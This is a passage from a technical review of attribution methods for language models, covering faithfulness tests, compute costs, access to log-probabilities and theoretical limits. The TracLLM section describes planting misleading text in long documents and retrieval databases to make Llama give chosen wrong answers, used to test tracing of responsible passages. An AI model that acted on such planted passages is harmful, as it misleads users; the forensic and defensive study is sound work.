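The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests how well all the scores together predict the response's log-probability when sentences are removed from the prompt. Each random mask removes some sentences, and the scores of the remaining ones are added up. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the model's actual log-probabilities for the response given the shortened prompts. A value of 1 means that the sums rank the shortened prompts in the same order as the log-probabilities do.

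Suppose sentences $a$ and $b$ state the same fact. The log-probability of the response is −2 if at least one of them is present and −10 otherwise, and an unrelated sentence $c$ adds 0.5. Two methods give these results:

| | Leave-one-out | Linear fit to all eight masks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0, 0, 0.5 | 4, 4, 0.5 |
| Top-1 drop | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top-2 drop | 0.5 | 8 |
| LDS | 0.57 | 0.81 |

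The top-1 test ranks the heatmap that misses the fact entirely above the one that finds both copies, and the other two tests reverse that order. Testing only the highest-scoring sentence is therefore unreliable whenever a prompt repeats information, as retrieved articles often do.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite did better on these measures than scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity, even when it used only 32 model runs per response. ContextCite has an advantage on the LDS because it fits its scores to the model's outputs on random masks, and the LDS tests predictions on masks of the same kind. The comparison with attention and gradients is still useful for finding which sentences could be removed with little effect on the response, but it is less informative about how the model processed the complete prompt.

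Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated MExGen on summarisation and question answering, also by removing the parts of the input with the highest scores. They concluded that its explanations were more faithful than the available alternatives, including explanations that the language models generated themselves. They also ran a user study, which is evidence of plausibility.

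## Tests in which the responsible input is known

Most faithfulness tests alter the input, which gives an advantage to methods that compute their scores from similar alterations. Researchers can avoid this by building cases where they already know which words drive the output. They compute the scores on the intact text and check whether those words rank highest. It is hard to make sure that the model uses those words, since putting a clue in a text doesn't guarantee it.

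### Shortcuts planted in training data

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues taught classifiers to rely on invented tokens. They took texts from SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, inserted the tokens at random positions, and chose each label to match the tokens instead of the text. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. The tokens followed one of three rules:

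- A single token, #0 or #1, gives the label.
- #0 or #1 gives the label only if a third special token is also present.
- #0 and #1 are both present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the last two rules, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary examples without changing their labels, so that no token alone would predict the label.

To check that the models had learned the rules, Bastings and colleagues tested them on new texts that all contained a shortcut. BERT and a recurrent network (an LSTM) classified at least 99.7% of these correctly. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing, so the rest of the text did not reveal the label. This is strong evidence that the models learned the single-token rule, but weaker evidence for the second rule, because every test text contained the third token and a model that ignored it would also have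 scored 100%. Training on ordinary examples with a stray token discourages models from ignoring the third token, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out.

The main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranks in the top one or two places. The precision figures are averages over the three datasets. Integrated gradients uses its best baseline for each model, and LIME uses 3,000 altered texts per explanation.

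| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

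The gradient norm is the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Results on the single-token tests also poorly predict results on the other tests. On IMDb, gradient × input found the LSTM's single token every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the token had an effect only if another token was also in the text.

Small choices within a method also affected the results. Averaging a token's slopes instead of taking their norm lowered BERT's precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. LIME improved greatly on longer texts when it used 1,000 altered texts instead of 100, but improved little more with 3,000.

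With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine BERT tests, whether it used 100 or 1,000 steps. Too few steps therefore can't explain its poor results here, although they might in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test. A possible reason is that BERT, like Llama, rescales each vector before the first layer, which largely cancels any change in an embedding's length. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline measure only the effect of such changes, while the gradient norm also measures sensitivity to changes in other directions.

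Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for finding simple token combinations in BERT. Gradient norms also outperformed gradient × input and integrated gradients in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's very different test on a fine-tuned Gemma-2b, which makes the result more credible. But each figure comes from a single trained model, and none of the three rules creates redundant evidence, the case where gradients and leave-one-out are most likely to fail.

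### "Japan" and "Tokyo"

For generated text, researchers can use associations that the model has already learned. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, built the LongRA (Long-Range Agreement) dataset from 15 kinds of related word pairs. ReAGent's tests use this dataset. One prompt mentions a flight that landed in Japan, adds an irrelevant sentence about a dream as a distractor, and ends with "I was staying in the capital,". GPT-2 continues with "Tokyo". A good attribution should highlight "Japan" and ignore the dream. Vafa and colleagues used only prompts for which the model's prediction was the same with and without the distractor.

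The test uses rationales, sets of words that are enough for the model to make the same prediction. Vafa and colleagues find short ones with a greedy search that starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the target's probability, until the target is the most likely next token. GPT-2 behaves strangely on text with gaps, often predicting "the" after an isolated "the", so Vafa and colleagues first fine-tune it on texts with missing words.

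For the other methods, they added words in order of their scores until the model made the original prediction. This took an average of 28.1 words for integrated gradients and 38.0 for gradient × input, compared with 7.1 for the greedy search. Rationales that long contain most of the prompt, so 99% of those from integrated gradients included the related word and none avoided the distractor. These results give little information about which words integrated gradients ranked highest.

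Zhao and Shan repeated the experiment in 2024 on the 354-million-parameter GPT-2. For each prompt, they limited every method to the number of words the greedy search had chosen. The first two columns below are their reported figures, and the third is the range those figures allow for rationales that do both.

| Method | Includes the related word | Avoids the distractor | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
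| Gradient × input | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0–47.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.7% | 50.3% | 49.0–50.3% |
| GradientSHAP | 100% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Attention rollout | 35.7% | 93.0% | 28.7–35.7% |
| Last-layer attention | 89.8% | 74.5% | 64.3–74.5% |
| Average attention | 93.6% | 70.7% | 64.3–70.7% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| ReAGent | 93.0% | 71.0% | 64.0–71.0% |

Neither column is sufficient alone, because a method that highlighted only the last few words would always avoid the distractor but never find "Japan". Attention rollout comes fairly close to doing this. ReAGent clearly does better than integrated gradients but is almost level with average attention, despite its much larger lead on Soft-NC. Zhao and Shan acknowledge that the greedy search has an advantage because it sets the length. These figures are mainly of historical interest, since they cover one small model.

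Vafa and colleagues used a similar design for German–English translation. They joined two unrelated sentences, and joined their translations, so each half of the translation should depend only on its own source sentence. Gradient norms again did much better than gradient × input, with rationales that included a word from the wrong source sentence 6% of the time, compared with 42%. The rate was 9% for the greedy search and 23% for integrated gradients.

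### TracLLM's search for responsible passages

When a model answers a question from long documents, a user may want to know which passages led to the answer. TracLLM, the method by Wang and colleagues, finds the $K$ most important passages with a search that discards most of the text early:

1. Repeatedly halve the text until there are more than $K$ groups of passages.
2. Score each group as if it were a single part of the input.
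3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores.
4. Halve the remaining groups and return to step 2, until each group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and $K = 5$, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and takes six rounds, scoring at most ten groups in each. It can't recover a passage from a group it has discarded.

TracLLM runs this search three times, scoring the groups differently each time. The first search uses the probability of the output given the group alone, and the second uses the group's leave-one-out score. The third uses a version of the Shapley value that averages only the largest 20% of the group's effects across random orders. Each search returns $K$ passages with their scores. TracLLM doubles the leave-one-out scores, gives each passage its highest score from the three searches, and selects the top $K$. A passage discarded by one search can therefore still be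 selected if another search returns it.

The modified Shapley value stays high for a passage that matters only in certain combinations. In toy functions A and B, each word's effect is 0 in one order and 1 in the other. With enough random orders, the largest 20% of effects are all 1, so every word scores 1 instead of 1/2. The scores no longer add up to the output, but this matters less here because TracLLM needs only a ranking. Choosing the largest effects can also inflate the score of an irrelevant passage.

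To test it, Wang and colleagues planted text that led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give a particular wrong answer. In one setting, they inserted the text at five random places in documents averaging about 10,000 to 18,000 words. In the other, they added five misleading passages to a database, and the model answered from 50 retrieved passages. Each method then had to name five passages. These are the shares of named passages that were planted, averaged over three datasets in each setting:

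| Method | Long documents | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| The model's own citations | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Shapley values, 5 or 10 random orders | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Each passage alone | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one of five planted texts leaves the other four in place. Scoring each passage alone worked nearly as well as TracLLM because any one of the planted texts was usually enough to produce the wrong answer. In tests with GPT-4o-mini where the wrong answer required two planted texts together, scoring each passage alone found only 14% of the planted texts in long documents and 36% among retrieved passages, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%.

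TracLLM's advantage over ordinary Shapley values is mostly speed. On one set of long documents, Shapley values with 20 random orders had a precision of 0.95 and took 1,876 seconds per answer, while TracLLM had a precision of 0.94 and took 404 seconds.

The gradient result depends more on the model than the table suggests. On the same documents, the gradient's precision was 0.06 with Llama, 0.12 with Qwen-2-7B, 0.26 with Gemma-3-1B and 0.42 with GLM-4-9B. Gradient noise in long inputs may explain the low scores. The only gradient scores compared were summed L1 norms, so the results don't show how integrated gradients or a modified backward pass would perform.

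Wang and colleagues also tested TracLLM on a real case, in which Google's AI search summary had suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of a joke on Reddit. Given 303 comments from the discussion and the bad advice, TracLLM identified the joke. However, it calculated the scores with Llama 3.1-8B, so the result shows which comment made the advice most likely for Llama, not what Google's model had relied on.

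### Saliency scores in long prompts

TracLLM scores whole passages. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested scores for individual tokens in prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. They hid a sentence giving the password to the invented "zone of Hagazin" in unrelated text, asked the model for the password at the end, and confirmed that it answered correctly. Their hit ratio is the share of a method's total score that goes to the system prompt (the general instructions at the start), the hidden sentence and the question.

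Their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds a number $\alpha_i$ to the attention score of token $i$ before the softmax, in every head and layer. It then chooses the numbers to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $y$ is the target token, $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for highlighting many tokens. The resulting numbers are the saliency scores.

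These are some of the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, show how many times higher the average relevant token scored than the average distractor token.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant vs distractor token, 1,000 | Relevant vs distractor token, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
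| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from random samples, and AT2 learns how to combine the weights of different attention heads. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail in long prompts, because they put over 90% of the total score on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. This is a problem for anyone who adds up scores over passages. But the last two columns show that every method separated the average relevant token from the average distractor at least as well in the longer prompt as in the shorter one. The hit ratio fell because the total was spread over far more distractor tokens.

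The hit ratio can therefore be low even if the ranking is perfect. The equal-scores row implies about 72 relevant tokens. If each of them scored 1 and each of the other 9,928 tokens scored 0.1, the hit ratio would be 6.8%, although the relevant tokens would rank above all the others.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered questions about the documents correctly. After they deleted half of the tokens, accuracy was 79.6% with the gradient norm and 81.7% with ABO, compared with 45.5% when every token had the same score. The gradient norm was therefore useful for choosing which half of a document to keep, even though its hit ratio was barely better than that of equal scores. The methods differed much more when only 5% of the tokens remained, with accuracies of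 10.1% for the gradient norm, 36.2% for AT2 and 51.2% for ABO.

The hit ratio also counts the whole system prompt as relevant, so a method that favoured the beginning and end of every prompt would score well without finding the password. Reporting the hidden sentence's rank separately would reveal this failure.

### Whether the model used the planted evidence

All these tests assume that the planted words caused the output and that the other words did not. The most direct check is to run the model without the planted words. In a version of TracLLM's test with three planted texts, Wang and colleagues did this and also removed the five passages that TracLLM had named:

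| Dataset | Wrong answers without planted text | With planted text | After removing TracLLM's passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, long documents | 0% | 77% | 3% |
| NarrativeQA, long documents | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| QMSum, long documents | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| NQ, retrieved passages | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| HotpotQA, retrieved passages | 17% | 68% | 19% |
| MS-MARCO, retrieved passages | 9% | 39% | 16% |

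The planted text was clearly responsible in the long documents, since the model never gave the chosen wrong answer without it. Its role is less certain in the retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, up to a quarter of the wrong answers might have occurred anyway, because of something else in the passages or false information the model had already learned. For those answers, an attribution that ignored the planted text could be correct, but the test would mark it wrong.

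The check covers the planted texts as a group and can't show which copy the model used. When Zhang and colleagues put three conflicting passwords in a prompt, models consistently favoured the first. If a model also relied on the first of five identical texts, a faithful method might give that copy nearly all the credit and rank the others no higher than unrelated passages. The method could score as little as 0.2 in TracLLM's test. The test therefore suits methods that find every passage capable of producing the answer. An investigator usually wants all of those passages, but a developer studying how the model produced the answer might need something else.

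ABO blurs the same distinction because it measures how much extra attention to a token would help produce the output, so a token the model had largely ignored could still score highly. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 50 maths problems that a model had misread and manually increased the attention to the words it had overlooked. The model then solved 45 of them. This suggests that attention biases are useful for correcting errors, but it also shows that the intervention can make a word influential when it previously had too little influence.

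The answer can also come from knowledge stored in the model. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the output's probability without any context, since a high value means that the model may not have needed the document. Invented names such as "Hagazin" largely avoid this problem. A document can also contradict the model's stored knowledge. If it says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and the model answers "Rome", the answer almost certainly came from the document. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares planted facts that agree with world knowledge with ones that conflict with it, in prompts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. It tests whether models cite the right evidence, but the same prompts could test attribution scores.

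LongRA's check is weaker because getting the same prediction without the distractor sentence shows that the model didn't need that sentence, but not that it needed "Japan". Replacing "Japan" with "France" and seeing whether the prediction changes from "Tokyo" to "Paris" would test that directly. Even if it did change, "capital" would still be part of the evidence, because without it the model might continue with "hotel" or "city", so a heatmap that ranked "capital" above "Japan" would not necessarily be wrong.

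## Computing cost and the access each method needs

Several comparisons used far fewer model runs than a method's designers intended, such as 32 steps for ReAGent and five for integrated gradients, so the compute a method needs affects the evidence about it as well as its practicality for users. The amount of compute depends largely on whether the user wants one score per prompt token or the full score matrix, which has a separate row for every output token.

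Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 200, and count one forward pass over the whole text as one unit. In training, a backward pass costs about two units, because it computes slopes for the model's weights as well as for the intermediate values. An attribution doesn't need the slopes for the weights, so its backward pass costs about one unit. The totals below are arithmetic, not measurements:

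| Method | One score per part, for the whole response | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 201 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 10,050 |
| Leave-one-out on every token | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 32 random ablations (scores for sentences only) | 32 | 32 |

Gradient × input takes by far the least compute to get a single score per token. For the matrix, gradient-based methods need a separate backward pass for each of the 200 output tokens, because each pass starts from one number. Leave-one-out needs no extra passes, because one teacher-forced pass returns the log-probabilities of all 200 tokens. It therefore takes about a tenth as much compute as integrated gradients for the matrix, and less than gradient × input when the response is longer than the prompt. For a 100-token question with 2,000 tokens of written reasoning, leave-one-out takes 101 units and gradient × input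 takes 2,001.

Each forward pass also takes more computation when the text is longer. *AttriBoT* uses the common estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 170 trillion operations to process these 1,200 tokens. If the prompt were ten times as long, each pass would take about 8.5 times as many operations. Gradient × input would still need two passes, but leave-one-out would need ten times as many passes, so its total computation would rise about 85-fold.

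### Memory, batching and cached text

The table leaves out memory, which is often the main limit for gradient methods. A forward pass can discard most intermediate values as soon as the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, storing one vector per token per layer takes about 0.3 gigabytes for 1,200 tokens. A backward pass typically needs ten or more such sets, or several gigabytes, in addition to the weights. Software can reduce this by storing some of the values and recomputing the rest, but recomputing adds roughly one forward pass, so gradient × input then takes about three units instead of two.

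Batching reduces the time but not the number of operations. The altered inputs in leave-one-out don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can run many of them together. It can also run the steps in integrated gradients together, although each step in the batch needs its own stored values.

Software settings can also make the same number of passes much slower. By default, Captum feeds the response to the model one token at a time to reproduce the original generation as closely as possible. With this setting off, the model processes the prompt and response in one pass, as assumed in the table. This is more efficient but can give slightly different logits.

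Finally, the table assumes every pass starts from scratch. But attention in GPT-type models is causal, so removing token 600 doesn't change the key and value vectors of the first 599 tokens, and the software can reuse them from the original run. In the example, this reduces the computation for leave-one-out from 1,001 units to about 584. The reduction is less than half because the response comes last, so the model has to process it again for each removed token.

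Random ablations gain very little from reuse. If each sentence has a 50% chance of being removed, only one sentence on average comes before the first gap, and the model has to recompute everything after it. But these passes are shorter because about half of the prompt is missing, so the 32 ablations take about 19 units.

### How AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out

AttriBoT combines this caching with two approximations. It scores sentences or paragraphs, not tokens, and tries to reproduce a large target model's leave-one-out scores with much less computation.

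In theory, caching halves the work, not counting the processing of the question and response. *AttriBoT* measured a speedup of about 1.6 times, with almost no change in the scores beyond small rounding differences.

The first approximation is hierarchical. It removes whole paragraphs one at a time, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then runs leave-one-out on the sentences in a prompt that contains only those paragraphs. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, and the method keeps two. The first stage takes ten passes over 90 sentences and the second takes 20 passes over 19, so the model processes 1,280 sentences. With exact leave-one-out, it would process 9,900, nearly eight times as many.

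This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between the paragraph effect and that sum was 0.97. As with MExGen, the first stage can discard a fact that appears in two paragraphs, so AttriBoT strongly recommends removing duplicate text before using the method.

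The second approximation replaces the target model with a smaller proxy model, preferably from the same family. The proxy calculates how likely the target's response is with each sentence removed from the input, without generating a response of its own. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.88.

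A more careful version uses the proxy only to discard unlikely sentences, and the target model scores the rest. To test this, *AttriBoT* used a statistical outlier test to find the sentences that scored unusually high under the target model. The 8-billion-parameter proxy ranked 85% of these in its top ten. A HotpotQA prompt has about 41 sentences on average, so keeping only the top ten would leave the target about a quarter of them to score, but could discard about one important sentence in seven.

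Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and *AttriBoT* reports that they still matched the target model's exact scores better than earlier methods did. Attribution could then take about one-thirtieth as long as generating the response. The tests covered about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with prompts averaging 1,249 to 4,116 tokens. Repeating the tests with Qwen 2.5 72B gave similar results, except that plain attention weights were surprisingly competitive for the compute they used.

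At the highest speed, a 300-fold speedup, mean average precision on HotpotQA fell by only 10%, measured against sentences that people had marked as important. The shortcuts preserved agreement with people better than agreement with the target model, so accuracy as an estimate of leave-one-out fell by more than 10%. The main comparison treats exact leave-one-out scores as the correct answer. A gradient method that does badly in it is a poor substitute for leave-one-out, but could still measure something else accurately.

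The correlation between a large model and its proxy is probably high typically in easy cases, where the answer is in one sentence and both models use that sentence. There is less reason to trust the proxy when investigating strange behaviour in the large model, because the proxy may not share that behaviour.

### Three levels of access

The cheapest method is useless if the user can't get the numbers it needs. Rezaee and colleagues call access to a model's internals white-box, access to its output probabilities gray-box and access to its text alone black-box. For generated text, gray-box access needs a further division, because some interfaces return probabilities only for text that the model has just written:

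| Available to the user | Methods this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Weights and internal values | Gradients, integrated gradients, AttnLRP, Grad-ELLM, HETA, Value Zeroing, Noiser |
| Log-probabilities of a supplied response | Leave-one-out, ContextCite, LIME and Shapley values for a whole response |
| Log-probabilities of newly generated tokens | Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values for a one-token answer, such as a label |
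| Text alone | MExGen with a text-similarity target, DBSA, gSMILE, trained surrogates |

Users who run an open model on their own hardware can use everything in the table. The third row is much more limited than the second. Suppose a model answers "The film failed because of its script", and the user deletes a sentence from the prompt. The model's new response might begin with "Critics". The interface then returns log-probabilities only for the new response, so the user can't tell how likely the original has become.

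If the output is a single label, a list of the most likely next tokens is usually enough. The user asks the model for "Positive" or "Negative", reads both log-probabilities from the list and subtracts one from the other. This difference equals the difference between the two logits if the interface returns the model's unadjusted probabilities. If one label is missing from the list, the user knows only that it is less likely than the last token shown.

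### What the main commercial interfaces offer

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give customers no gradients for their closed models, and in 2026 their newest models mostly return no log-probabilities either.

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its main interface, describes an option that returns the log-probability of each generated token and of up to 20 alternatives. It lists no parameter for scoring a response that the user supplies. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they turn off the model's reasoning by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users of those two models can't get log-probabilities.

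The option has not always worked well on earlier models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.1 returned five, but OpenAI plans to shut it down in April 2027. A study that depends on these log-probabilities may therefore be impossible to repeat later.

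Google has also reduced access to log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025. A year later, J_Kvt found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). A reply on Google's developer forum described this as intended behaviour for all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, said they had stopped working on 2.5 too. The reports of missing log-probabilities come from forum posts, which are weaker evidence than official documentation.

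Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* lists Claude among the models that don't provide them at all.

### Working with text alone

Users who see only text can still estimate probabilities by sampling. If a model answers "Positive" in 90 of 100 responses to the original prompt and in 60 of 100 after the user removes a sentence, the removal lowers the estimated probability of "Positive" by 0.3. The main problem is the number of responses needed. Leave-one-out on 40 sentences takes 41 passes if log-probabilities are available, but 4,100 responses at 100 samples per prompt, and sampling error would still hide small effects.

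Always taking the most likely answer would need only one response per prompt, but as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, the user would then notice a change only when a different answer became the most likely. Some interfaces no longer offer this option. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and a temperature of 0 normally means taking the most likely one. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a newer, Chinese edition of Anthropic's compatibility guide. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers.

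For free text, MExGen's text-similarity targets and DBSA compare whole responses. DBSA takes a lot of computation for long prompts. With five neighbours for each token and 20 responses per neighbour, a 1,000-token prompt would need about 100,000 responses, or 20 million output tokens if each response had 200. A user could make this practical by testing only a few suspicious words, such as a person's name.

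Prompt caching can lower or raise the price of repeated requests. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has charged 1.25 times the normal input price to write text to the cache, and a discounted price when a later request reuses that text. Caching should therefore help a user who samples 100 responses to the same altered prompt, but it wastes money on altered prompts sent only once. Developers can mark which part of the prompt to cache, so they pay to store only the beginning that many versions share.

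These methods measure the prompt's total influence on the answer and can't isolate its direct influence. OpenAI returns reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, so a user can't score individual steps or replace one to see what changes.

One of two ways to avoid most of the repeated requests is to use a surrogate trained in advance, like that of Rezaee and colleagues. They tested theirs on open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they treated as closed.

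The other way is to give the prompt and the closed model's response to an open model and apply any of these methods to that model. AttriBoT's proxies work this way, since they need only the target model's text. When *AttriBoT* used Mistral 7B as the proxy for Llama 3.1 70B, the shortcuts still worked, but somewhat less well than with a proxy from the Llama family. Customers of a closed model usually have no open model from the same family, and they have no exact scores to check the proxy against. The result explains why the open model assigns the response a high probability, which may not be why the closed model wrote it.

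## What attribution scores cannot establish

Full access to a model's weights and unlimited computing power would remove the need for a proxy and most of the sampling error. Attribution scores still could not settle some questions, because two models that behave differently can have identical scores.

### Same score, opposite behaviour

People often use attribution scores to predict how an output would change if the input changed. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a developer might want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that some popular methods can do no better than guessing the answers to such questions.

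Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to a fixed total. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The problem already appears with a single feature. Suppose its value is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then leaves no choice about the score, which has to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Here are three possible models, each made of two straight lines that meet at 0.8:

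| Value of the feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of Model 1 and lowers that of Model 2. Models 1 and 3 are identical near the input, but one has a score of 1 and the other 0. The score depends on the model's behavior at the baseline, which does not determine the slope at the input. Linearity extends the example to inputs with many features, because a model can ignore all but one.

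In the general theorem, a user has to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as a rising output and a falling one, and may use any rule that depends only on the scores. Let $p$ be the probability that the rule recognises a rising model, and $q$ the probability that it recognises a falling one, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

$$p + q \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives $p = q = 0.5$, so no rule is guaranteed to beat it.

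The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that behave in either way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second assumption.

This is a worst-case result about everything a network could compute, so it doesn't mean that integrated gradients is wrong half of the time on networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages, using the functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of $x^n$ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, the sign of a complete and linear score at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. That condition isn't quite sufficient.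 For $n = 2$ and a baseline that is equally likely to be 0.75 or −0.75, the signs differ about 30% of the time. With a baseline of 0.75 alone, which also meets the condition, they differ only about 2.5% of the time, because a baseline close to the input makes the score much more like a slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets, none of which contained text, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing, both at predicting whether the output would rise or fall and at finding the features that mattered most. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

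### Asking the model directly

Words don't vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to edits of a text. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof carries over to discrete features with more than a few possible values, and it is easy to construct a similar example with words. Suppose two classifiers both give a blank review a logit of 0 and the one-word review "great" a logit of 4. A complete method must give "great" a score of 4 in both. But for the review "decent", one classifier might give a logit of 3 and the other −3.

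A user can answer the question for each classifier by running it once on "decent", without an attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly point out that, for continuous features, a user with a precise question can answer it by running the model repeatedly.

They calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the user wants to know whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$. A test that tries $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

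$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially if several features can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features. Direct testing is practical for a narrow question, such as whether an applicant's name affects a decision, but it can't replace a heatmap for someone who doesn't know which words to test. A reasonable compromise is to use the heatmap to choose a few edits and test them on the model.

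### When methods disagree

A developer who computes several heatmaps for the same prediction may find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

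Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common.
- **Rank agreement** counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both lists.
- **Sign agreement** counts only the shared features that have the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.
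- **Rank correlation** compares the order of a whole set of features.
- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order.

One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on a news topic classifier, using the top 11 words of each text, about a quarter of its length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words. Rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. Too few samples are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because LIME and KernelSHAP were each run with 500 altered texts, and their scores had stopped changing significantly by then. The classifier was an LSTM, so the figures may not apply to transformers.

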